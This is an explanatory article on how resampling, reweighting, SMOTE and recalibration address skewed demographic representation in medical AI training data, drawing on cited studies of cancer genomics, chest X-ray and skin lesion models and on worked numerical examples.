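# Resampling and Transfer Learning as Remedies for Skewed Training Data in Medical AI

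## Skewed training data and the idea of correcting it before training

Medical AI models often work less well for patients who are scarce in their training data, and resampling and transfer learning are two kinds of remedy. These models are programs that find patterns in the records of past patients, which are their training data, and use them to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or whether a person with cancer is likely to live another three years. When most of the records come from men, for example, or from people of European descent, the models often make more mistakes on other patients.

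A subgroup is a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic such as sex, race, ancestry, age band or skin tone. Its group share is the fraction of the training data that comes from it. A subgroup performance gap is the difference between a model's performance on one subgroup and on another, on a stated metric. Resampling changes the group shares by repeating patients from small groups or dropping patients from large ones. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned from one dataset or group to build a model for another. For example, a developer might train a model on the large group first and then adapt it to the small one. Both methods are based on the idea that a skewed sample caused the gap, so how much they help depends on whether that is true.

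### How skewed the data are

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection of tumour samples with molecular and clinical data, is a standard resource for models that predict how a cancer will develop. Gao and Cui (2020), in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities*, report its ancestry mix as 80.5% European American, 9.2% African American, 6.1% East Asian American and 3.6% Native American. A count of 9,899 TCGA patients in *Ancestry-specific predisposing germline variants in cancer* gives similar figures for the larger groups (82.7% European, 9.8% African, 6.6% East Asian) but only 0.4% for Native or Latin American ancestry. The measured share of the smallest groups evidently depends a good deal on how those groups are defined.

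These percentages understate the shortage in practice, because developers do not train a model on all of TCGA at once. They pick a cancer, a type of measurement, an outcome and a time limit, and each choice leaves fewer patients. Gao and Cui assembled 1,600 such prediction tasks but kept only the 447 that had at least five African American and five European American patients in each outcome class, because the rest were too sparse for a reliable experiment. Newer collections are also skewed. A 2026 survey, *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?*, found that Europeans made up more than 78% of the samples with a recorded ancestry in the Human Tumor Atlas Network, a more recent cancer resource.

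The imbalance between the sexes is milder in chest X-ray datasets, and it varies more from one dataset to another. ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health, is 56.5% male, and CheXpert, from Stanford, is about 60% male, according to *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). Women account for 47.7% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, according to *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports that PadChest is evenly split and UKA-CXR is 65% male.

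The same data are far more skewed by race. In the samples analysed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, White patients supply 78% of the CheXpert scans and 77% of the MIMIC-CXR scans, while Black patients supply 7% and 19%. The racial groups also differ in age and sex. Black patients in the CheXpert sample are on average five to eight years younger than the White and Asian patients, and women make up 60% of the Black patients in MIMIC-CXR but 43% of the White ones. Changing the racial mix therefore also changes the mix by age and sex.

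Skin imaging is the extreme case. Dermatologists grade skin by how it reacts to sunlight, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest). *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) found 106,950 images in 21 open datasets. Only 2,436 of them had a recorded skin type, and of those, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024) found skin type recorded in three of 54 datasets. One of the three, Fitzpatrick 17k, has 635 images of type VI, but these make up only 4% of its images with a known type. A 2026 review of reviews, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, found skin tone labels in only three of 35 public datasets.

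Much of the data is therefore both heavily skewed and missing the patient details needed to measure the skew. This problem extends beyond dermatology. Of the 179 human studies in a public archive of cancer scans, 43% report patients' sex and 30% report their race, according to *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*. These gaps limit the remedies, because a developer cannot repeat or reweight patients from a group that the data do not identify.

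### Why ordinary training favours the large group

Most training procedures work by reducing a single number. As Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, describe it, a typical algorithm adds up its prediction errors over the individual patients and adjusts the model to make the total as small as possible. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation; the plainer name used here is ordinary training. Every patient counts the same, so every group counts in proportion to its size. With two groups A and B,

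average error = (share of A × error on A) + (share of B × error on B).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training patients belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the model could learn either of two rules. The first gets 10% of group A and 40% of group B wrong, which makes 90 + 40 = 130 mistakes. The second gets 12% of group A and 25% of group B wrong, which makes 108 + 25 = 133. Ordinary training produces the first rule because it makes fewer mistakes in total, even though the second would lower group B's error rate by 15 percentage points and raise group A's by only two. Had the groups been the same size, the average error rates would have been 25% and 18.5%, and training would have produced the second rule.

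The skew in this example does harm only because the two groups need different rules. If a disease looks the same in both groups, the rule that works best for A also works best for B, and the skew does little harm. Gao and Cui tested this with simulated patients. A model trained on the pooled data showed no significant performance gap between the groups when they had the same distribution but very different sizes, or when they had different distributions but equal sizes. The gap appeared only when the groups differed in both size and distribution. Real patient groups seem to differ in distribution at least some of the time. In the typical TCGA task that Gao and Cui examined, about 10% of the gene or protein measurements differed in average level between African American and European American patients.

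A second difficulty is how many patients a group has, whatever its share of the data. A modern neural network is flexible enough to learn one pattern for women and another for men if something in the image reveals the patient's sex, but it needs enough women to do so. In the gene-expression tasks, Gao and Cui gave their network 200 measurements per patient, and the smallest tasks they kept could have as few as five African American patients in an outcome class. Among 200 measurements, a few will separate five patients from another five by chance, and such a pattern fails on new patients.

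A group that makes up a small share of the training data is usually small in number too, but these are different problems. Ten percent of a million patients is 100,000 people, which is plenty to learn from, while 10% of 120 is only 12. Repeating those 12 patients until each appears nine times gives them as much weight as the other 108, but it adds no new patients.

### Measuring performance in each group

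Whether a gap exists between groups depends partly on the metric. In a hypothetical example, a model gives every patient either a 60% or a 10% risk of having a disease, and a clinic flags patients with a 60% risk for follow-up. The clinic tries the model on 1,000 patients from each of two groups. Prevalence, the fraction of patients who have the disease, is 30% in group A and 15% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
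|---|---|---|
| Have the disease, flagged | 240 | 60 |
| Have the disease, not flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Do not have it, not flagged | 540 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 240/300 = 80% | 60/150 = 40% |
| False-positive rate | 160/700 = 23% | 40/850 = 5% |
| Disease rate among the flagged | 240/400 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Disease rate among the rest | 60/600 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
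| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate, is the fraction of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of patients without the disease whom it flags. Both depend on the clinic's cut-off for flagging, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In both groups, 60% of the patients to whom this model assigns a 60% risk have the disease, as do 10% of those to whom it assigns a 10% risk.

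A model's calibration can get worse without changing its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk in group B would leave its AUROC at 0.68 but make its calibration much worse.

The invented model is perfectly calibrated, but it misses an alarming 60% of the sick patients in group B, compared with 20% in group A. One possible remedy is to require equal error rates, a condition known as equalized odds. Suppose the model keeps its two risk values but flags group B at group A's rates. It would then flag 80% of group B's 150 sick patients, which is 120, and 23% of its 850 healthy ones, about 194. Only 38% of these 314 flagged patients have the disease, but the model still assigns each of them a 60% risk, so it is no longer calibrated for group B.

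When disease prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model that is calibrated in each group cannot also have equal error rates across groups at every cut-off. The odds of disease among flagged patients equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates, that ratio is the same for both, so flagged patients in the group with higher prevalence are more likely to have the disease, and one predicted risk cannot be right for both groups. A model that can give the groups different risk values (for example, 38% instead of 60% for flagged patients in group B) can match their error rates at a particular cut-off and stay calibrated. Xu and colleagues cite a more general result by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, that the usual fairness metrics are incompatible except in highly restricted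 special cases.

Both groups in the table have 1,000 patients, so group shares played no part in these results. The gap in sensitivity comes with a lower prevalence in group B and a model that is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in that group. A gap on one metric alone is therefore weak evidence that a skewed sample is to blame.

### Before, during or after training

Researchers commonly divide the remedies by when they act, into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, as Xu and colleagues do. Pre-processing changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. It includes resampling and, by convention, reweighting, which counts some patients' errors more heavily than others'. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty when predictions depend on the patient's race. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's output, often by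 recalibrating the predicted risks separately for each group.

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) add an earlier stage, which they call algorithm design, in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review of 35 studies, most of which reported success. This stage includes deciding whether to give the model a patient's race and which outcome the model should predict.

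Transfer learning is hard to place in this scheme. Gadhoumi and colleagues classify it as in-processing, based on two studies, one of them Gao and Cui's. That is defensible, since transfer learning changes only the training procedure and leaves the records as they were. As a remedy for skewed data, though, it has more in common with resampling than with a fairness penalty. Both resampling and transfer learning change which patients the model learns from, and in what order, while a penalty keeps the sample and changes the training goal. By the same reasoning, it is natural to treat synthetic patients, artificial records that stand in for missing ones, as a third remedy.

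Of these options, balancing the data understandably became the default advice, since uneven group shares are easy to spot and seem to suggest their own remedy, and resampling works with any model without changes to the algorithm. Larrazabal and colleagues, whose experiments varied the sex mix of X-ray training sets, called on the agencies that approve diagnostic software to recommend gender balance explicitly. A July 2026 review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, still lists balanced sampling and reweighting among the options developers of skin models should consider. Even advocates tend to regard balancing existing data as second best. Xu and colleagues consider well-planned collection of more data always the better solution, and Gao and Cui see recruiting more minority patients as the ultimate remedy.

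Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the systems are meant to be used. Representative data can still be unbalanced. A US dataset with the same proportion of Black patients as the US population would be representative, but Black patients would still be a small minority in it.

The rule does not yet bind medical devices either. The high-risk category includes AI safety components of regulated products, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Lawmakers postponed this part of the Act in a 2026 amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's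 Annex III. But in September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection bodies, warned in a press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that a parallel reform of EU device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

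## How resampling and reweighting work

Ordinary training counts every patient equally, whereas resampling and reweighting count some more than others. An invented dataset of 10,000 patients illustrates how the procedures differ. Of the 9,000 patients in group A, 1,800 (20%) are sick and 7,200 are healthy. Of the 1,000 in group B, 100 (10%) are sick and 900 are healthy.

### Dropping, repeating and weighting patients

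Random undersampling shrinks the large group to the size of the small one. The developer keeps 1,000 randomly chosen patients from group A and trains on 2,000 patients instead of 10,000. This is simple but wasteful, because it discards about 1,600 of A's 1,800 sick patients and leaves the model only about 300 sick patients in total to learn from.

In random oversampling, the developer keeps every record and adds copies of records drawn at random from B, with replacement, until B also has 9,000. Each B patient then appears nine times on average. The training set grows to 18,000 records but still describes only 10,000 people.

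Neural networks learn from small batches of patients, one after another, so resampling can be done within each batch. An ordinary batch of 32 would contain about 29 patients from A and three from B, whereas a balanced sampler draws 16 from each. Over 10,000 draws, each B patient is drawn about five times on average, and each A patient slightly more than 0.5 times. An A patient missed in one pass through the data will probably be drawn in the next, so balanced batches repeat B's patients without permanently discarding A's.

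Reweighting achieves the same emphasis as resampling without repeating or omitting any records. The training procedure multiplies each patient's error by a weight before adding up the errors. With a weight of 5 for each B patient and 5/9 for each A patient, both groups have a total weight of 5,000. The balanced sampler gives patients these same weights on average.

Extra weight on a few patients makes the result depend more on who those few happen to be. Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise average:

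effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here that is 10,000² / (1,000 × 5² + 9,000 × (5/9)²) = 3,600. Weighting the groups equally keeps more information than undersampling, which leaves 2,000 patients, but much less than the original 10,000. The formula describes a simple average, so it is only a rough guide to what a complex model loses.

Developers can also rebalance the data only partially. Doubling the weight of B's patients raises B's share from 10% to 18% and still leaves an effective sample size of about 9,300. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) treats the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance, and notes that developers usually choose them by rule of thumb. On standard image and text datasets, optimising the weights along with the model significantly improved existing weighting methods.

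None of these procedures adds a patient. B has 100 real sick patients before and after, whether they count once, five times or nine.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, tries to get around this by making new records instead of copies. For a sick patient in B, the algorithm compares measurements to find the most similar sick patients in B, usually five. It picks one of these neighbours, subtracts the original patient's measurements from the neighbour's, multiplies the differences by a random number between 0 and 1, and adds the results to the original patient's measurements. For example, if the original patient is 60 with a systolic blood pressure of 150, the neighbour is 70 with a pressure of 130, and the random number is 0.3, the new record describes a 63-year-old with a pressure of 144.

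The new records vary more than copies do, but they all lie on lines between the same 100 people. If those 100 include nobody with an unusual form of the disease, neither will the synthetic records. Interpolation also makes little sense for some data, such as blood groups, which have no halfway point. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that SMOTE can produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient would have. Xu and colleagues list SMOTE among the ways to enlarge a small demographic group, but add that doing so without overfitting is hard with complicated health records. For images, developers turn to generative models instead.

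### The reweighing of Kamiran and Calders

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, designed their weights for a different problem. They had in mind data such as hiring records, in which one group has fewer good outcomes because past decisions were unfair. Their aim was a training set in which group and outcome are statistically independent. Each patient in group a with outcome y gets the weight

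w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

The numerator is the share of patients who would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. In the example, overall prevalence is 19%, so the weights are:

- A, sick: 0.90 × 0.19 / 0.18 = 0.95
- A, healthy: 0.90 × 0.81 / 0.72 = 1.0125
- B, sick: 0.10 × 0.19 / 0.01 = 1.9
- B, healthy: 0.10 × 0.81 / 0.09 = 0.9

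B's sick patients now have a total weight of 190 and its healthy patients 810. Weighted prevalence is 19% in both groups, so group and outcome are no longer linked. But B's total weight is still 1,000 out of 10,000, so this method does not correct for B's scarcity.

Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample each of the four combinations to its target size, so that B would have 190 sick and 810 healthy records. They repeat or drop records either at random or with a preference for those near the boundary between the two predicted outcomes, where they think past unfairness is most likely to have changed the decision.

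Whether to remove the link between group and label depends on where it came from. Kamiran and Calders give a medical example in which researchers survey patients in different hospitals, and one researcher is quicker than the others to record anxiety. The resulting difference between hospitals is an artefact, so removing it is reasonable. But if the disease is in fact twice as common in group A as in group B, the weights remove a real difference, and a model that can tell the groups apart will overestimate risk in B.

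### Balancing groups, outcomes or both

In the machine learning literature, "imbalance" usually means that one outcome is rarer than the other. Xu and colleagues point out that resampling for fairness instead aims to represent demographic groups properly. Resampling software works the same way in either case, so it is easy to balance the wrong quantity. The table gives the total weight of each kind of patient in the example, scaled so that all the weights sum to 10,000.

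| | A, sick | A, healthy | B, sick | B, healthy | B's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,800 | 7,200 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Kamiran–Calders weights | 1,710 | 7,290 | 190 | 810 | 10% | 9,905 |
| Groups balanced | 1,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 50% | 3,600 |
| Outcomes balanced | 4,737 | 4,444 | 263 | 556 | 8% | 6,156 |
| Both balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,355 |

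Balancing outcomes alone reduces B's total weight, because B has proportionately fewer sick patients than A and most of the extra weight on the sick goes to A. Balancing both group and outcome gives each sick B patient a weight of 25 and leaves an effective sample size of about 1,355. Undersampling to the same balance would cut each of the four combinations to 100 patients, leaving 400 people for training.

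Resampling can also enlarge only one combination. For the invented patients, this means repeating B's sick patients until there are 225, which raises B's prevalence to A's 20%. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, include this option when they compare target sizes on ten tabular datasets from finance, health care, education and criminology. Double prioritised sampling, a method developed for medical data, also repeats only the sick patients of one small group.

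On a dataset of personal incomes, with race as the protected characteristic, Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues obtained the highest overall accuracy with targets like those of Kamiran and Calders. Making all four combinations the same size gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity (the fraction of negative cases that the model gets right), but a developer can often get the same improvement without resampling by moving the cut-off.

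### What balancing does to predicted risks

A risk model estimates how often patients like a given patient were sick in the training data, so changing the mix of sick and healthy patients changes its predictions. Giving each sick patient k times the weight of a healthy one in training makes the model's predicted odds (the number of sick patients per healthy patient) k times too high.

A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. When the developer balances both groups and outcomes, a sick patient in A weighs four times as much as a healthy one, and a sick patient in B nine times as much. If the model can infer the patient's group, from the recorded ancestry or from features correlated with it, the odds become 4 to 9 in A and 9 to 9 in B. The model then predicts a risk of about 31% for a patient in A and 50% for a patient in B, though both have a true risk of 10%. A clinic that treats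 everyone above 40% would treat only the patient in B. A model that could not tell the groups apart would give both patients the same inflated risk, between 31% and 50%.

The other schemes distort risk less. Balancing outcomes alone turns a 10% risk into about 32% in both groups. The Kamiran–Calders weights turn it into about 9% in A and 19% in B. Balancing the groups alone doesn't change prevalence within each group, so the risk stays at 10% if the model can infer group.

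The clinical evidence comes from studies that balanced outcomes, not demographic groups, but the mechanism is the same. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of the women. The researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict malignancy from age, tumour diameter and the number of small growths in the tumour. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, but all three methods made the predicted risks far too high.

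The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the shift in log odds that would make the average prediction correct. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. The intercept was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. This is very close to the expected drop of 1.44, the natural logarithm of the 4.2 benign tumours per malignant one in the training data. In simulated data with a prevalence of 1%, or 99 negative cases per positive one, the intercepts were −4.5 or lower, and the logarithm of 99 is 4.6.

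At a cut-off of 50%, the uncorrected models caught only about 30% of the cancers, while the balanced ones caught 69% to 75% but gave more false alarms. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results from the uncorrected models just by lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the prevalence in the training data. A doctor who relied on the balanced models' risk estimates would refer too many women for specialist surgery. At cut-offs of 30% or more, using the balanced models was worse than treating nobody, once unnecessary treatments were counted against them.

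Andersen and colleagues extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and a range of algorithms, including neural networks. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, and calibration generally got worse. The largest gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. It also raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, from 0.016 to 0.118. The researchers balanced sick and healthy patients one to one throughout and acknowledge that a milder ratio might do less damage.

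In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 kinds of dataset, 2,000 times each. At a prevalence of 2%, undersampling improved the AUROC of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 0.71 to 0.84, and that of a random forest, an average of many decision trees, from 0.78 to 0.82. Plain logistic regression on the uncorrected data also reached 0.84, so in that setting a simpler model did just as well without discarding any patients. On average, no model trained on balanced data was better calibrated than those trained on unbalanced data.

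This drawback is easy to miss. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported a measure of calibration. It also cites an analysis of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, in which random over- and undersampling generally did not raise the AUROC and led to overestimated risks.

### Recalibrating the model afterwards

When developers know the factor k, they can recover the true odds by dividing the model's odds by k. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, propose a correction of this kind for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, it generally gave much better calibration than balancing alone, with the same AUROC. Developers can also estimate the shift from the data. Van den Goorbergh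 and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the original, unbalanced patient data, which brought the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

Balancing both groups and outcomes makes the predicted risks harder to correct, because k is 4 in A and 9 in B. If the developer divided everyone's odds by the overall factor, about 4.3, patients with a 10% risk would get a prediction of 9% in A and 19% in B. To get both right, the developer has to recalibrate each group separately, which requires enough patients from B and knowing each new patient's group when the model is in use.

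*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested resampling on five public datasets, one of them medical, using two algorithms that combine many decision trees. The division by k corrected for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because interpolation changes what the sick patients look like as well as how many there are. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls, did work for SMOTE. Both learn the correction from held-out patients. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the original model without SMOTE.

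In the same tests, undersampling was much more harmful than SMOTE. On a dataset with 70 negative cases for every positive one, undersampling increased the gap from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. Liu attributes most of this to lost data, since only about 50 training records remained, and supports this with a control model trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size. But that subsample had the same altered outcome mix as the undersampled data, so the control cannot separate the effect of losing data from the effect of changing the mix.

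### Repeated patients and overfitting

A learning algorithm treats copies of a patient as separate people. Many decision-tree programs have a safeguard that forbids any rule covering fewer than, say, 20 records. Suppose a developer oversamples the invented dataset until all four combinations have 7,200 records each. Each of B's 100 sick patients then appears about 72 times. One patient's copies can satisfy the safeguard, so the tree can make a rule that fits only that person.

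In simulations by Carriero and colleagues with a prevalence of 2%, a typical training set had about 36 sick patients among 1,797, so oversampling repeated each one roughly 49 times. The AUROC of XGBoost, a popular tree-based algorithm, fell from 0.82 to 0.76, and its calibration slope fell from 0.84 to 0.25. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Shifting the intercept does not change the slope, which is one reason Carriero and colleagues could not always repair a model by recalibrating it. Logistic regression has much less room to memorise individual patients, and its AUROC stayed at 0.84.

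Part of the XGBoost result may come from how the models were tuned. Carriero and colleagues balanced the data first and then chose the algorithm's settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to test on. Copies of the same patient were therefore probably on both sides of each split, which favours settings that let the model memorise its training data. The same mistake is worse in a final evaluation, because if a developer duplicates patients before setting aside a test set, some test patients will also be in the training data and the model's score will be too high. Liu avoided this by resampling only within the training portion of each split.

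SMOTE should in principle reduce overfitting, since its synthetic records can all differ. In the simulations it did little better than plain copying, with a slope of 0.22 for XGBoost. In Andersen and colleagues' data, the AUROC of one automated system for predicting undiagnosed diabetes fell from 0.84 to 0.73 after SMOTE but stayed at 0.84 after undersampling.

### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

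Weights matter when a model cannot fit every patient and must trade some errors against others. A large neural network may not face this trade-off, since it often has enough parameters to classify every training patient correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018) studied the effect of weights in that case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect on predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The result also held for a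 language model, and when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

Byrd and Lipton also ran an experiment closer to the problem of under-represented patients. They removed some of the photographs of cats or dogs from the training set and weighted the training errors to compensate. Despite the weighting, the networks were still biased towards the animal with more photographs.

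Reweighting multiplies each patient's training error by a weight, so it has no effect on an error of zero. In classification the error never quite reaches zero, so a network that already gets every patient right keeps becoming more confident. For linear models, theorists have proved that the boundary between the two predicted outcomes then settles in a position that depends only on the nearest patients on each side, regardless of the weights assigned to them. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides theory for why the effect of reweighting fades in deep networks. Oversampling should also lose its effect, because copies of a patient sit in the same place as the original. Undersampling does change the result, because it removes patients.

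In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result for networks that predict a number. ERM is ordinary training. Each training step moves the model by some mixture of the training patients' data, and the weights affect only the proportions of the mixture. If the model has more parameters than there are patients, and the patients' data are not redundant, only one of the points these mixtures can reach fits every patient exactly, and weighted and ordinary training both end there by different routes. The proof covers very wide networks, including those trained with methods that keep changing the weights to favour whichever group the model predicts worst. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, all the methods ended with the same model.

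Weights can still be useful in practice because their effect lasts for some time. Byrd and Lipton note that developers typically fine-tune the language model they tested for three or four passes, while the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to wear off. A developer who stops training early may therefore keep much of the intended effect. Penalizing large parameter values also restores some of it, but the strength of the penalty then partly determines how much the weights count, and nobody has a principled way to choose it for that purpose. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data.

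Another approach is to freeze most of the network and retrain only its last layer. That layer may have fewer parameters than there are patients, in which case training must trade off errors between patients and the weights affect the result again. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses how to choose weights in this setting. It also describes earlier work showing that, in models large enough to fit all the training data, a modified training error can succeed where simple weights fail.

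## What happens when a group's share of the training data is varied

To test whether a group's share of the training data matters, researchers replace men with women in steps (or young patients with old ones) while keeping the total number of patients fixed. They train a new model at each step and test it separately on each group. Resampling and reweighting, by contrast, keep the same patients and change how much each one counts.

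If a skewed mix causes the gap, models should do better on whichever sex makes up most of their training data, and the gap should close near an even split. On a graph of performance against the share of women, the men's line and the women's line would cross. Parallel lines would point to some other cause, and flat lines would mean that the mix makes no difference. Because the total number of patients is fixed, a group's share rises and falls with its number of patients, so a single set of these experiments cannot show which of the two matters.

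### Chest X-rays with more or fewer women

Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women. They used three network designs on two public datasets, ChestX-ray14 (the NIH dataset) and CheXpert, and repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Men and women had the same number of images of each disease, so a difference in prevalence could not explain the results.

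When a sex supplied only 25% of the training images, the average AUROC for patients of that sex across all the diseases was significantly lower than with an even mix. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no further significant gain. An even mix therefore served each sex about as well as a training set made up entirely of that sex, which is the evidence behind the researchers' call for gender balance. The result also suggests diminishing returns. Each NIH split had 48,568 images, so even half of one is a lot, and the result might not hold for a dataset of a few hundred.

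In the same experiments, women's results for some diseases stayed below men's even when the model had trained only on women, which suggests that balancing the data may not close every gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) followed this up with a more careful sample in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. The two datasets have between one and 184 images per patient, so a few very sick people can dominate the training. Weng and colleagues therefore took one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where they could, and trained separate models for each disease on data from 0%, 50% or 100% women. They repeated this on ten splits of the data and always tested on equal numbers of men and women.

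For most of the six diseases that both datasets label, the models did better on one sex at every training mix, or about equally well on both. The most striking case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which the models detected better in men on the NIH data, whatever the share of women in training, and better in women on CheXpert. A fixed difference between male and female bodies could hardly produce opposite gaps for the same disease.

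Weng and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in women's X-rays. They cropped the lower two fifths off every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of women and men from one dataset and tested them on the other. The large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH images, regardless of which dataset the model had trained on. In this case the gap seems to come more from the test images or their labels than from the training mix, and label errors are one possible cause.

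Newer models do not always show a gap between the sexes. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports results for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, on the 25,595 images of the official NIH test set. The AUROC averaged over all diseases was 0.809 for men and 0.806 for women, and at a higher image resolution it was 0.825 and 0.824. The spread across ages was much larger, with 0.749 for patients under 40 and 0.805 for those aged 40 to 59 at the lower resolution. These figures do not rule out a gap between the sexes like the one in pneumothorax, because an average over many diseases can hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

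### Skin, heart, lungs and brain

In skin lesion classification, the gap in performance between men and women does shift with the training mix, but not symmetrically. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*, trained models to tell malignant from benign lesions using five mixes of men and women. Each mix had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and of patients above and below 60. The ordinary model did better on men when the training set was 75% or 100% male, showed no significant difference when it was 50% or 75% female, and did better on women only when it was 100% female.

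The datasets in this study differed in size. The balanced set had 8,824 images for training and validation, twice as many as the all-male set, so any advantage of the balanced mix may come partly from its size. Each sex still got its best results from a model trained only on that sex, even though the two single-sex datasets were the smallest. This differs from the chest X-ray result, where the second half of a same-sex training set did not improve results.

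*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) extended the range to more extreme mixes. The ordinary model did equally well on men and women when women made up 50%, 75% or even 95% of the training data, but it did substantially worse on women when the data were mostly or entirely male. A small minority of men was apparently enough for the model to do well on men, which was not true for women. A 50:50 split would be safe here, but it is not the only mix that works.

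Balancing the sexes with SMOTE had opposite effects in two small heart-disease datasets. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, used random forests to predict deaths from heart failure in one dataset and to detect coronary artery disease in the other. They used SMOTE to add synthetic records of women until there were as many women as men. The table gives averages over 100 runs. A missed case is a death the model failed to predict or a patient with coronary disease it did not flag.

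| | Heart failure, original mix | Heart failure, balanced | Coronary disease, original mix | Coronary disease, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 209 | 272 | 522 | 715 |
| Accuracy, all patients | 84.2% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Missed cases, women | 36.0% | 85.3% | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed cases, men | 28.5% | 67.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

In the coronary data, balancing the training set by sex nearly eliminated missed cases among women without worsening results for men, and it reversed the gap between the sexes. In the heart failure data, it made results much worse for both sexes. Straw and colleagues suggest that the two conditions may differ, or that training on men and women together makes the model less accurate when their warning signs conflict.

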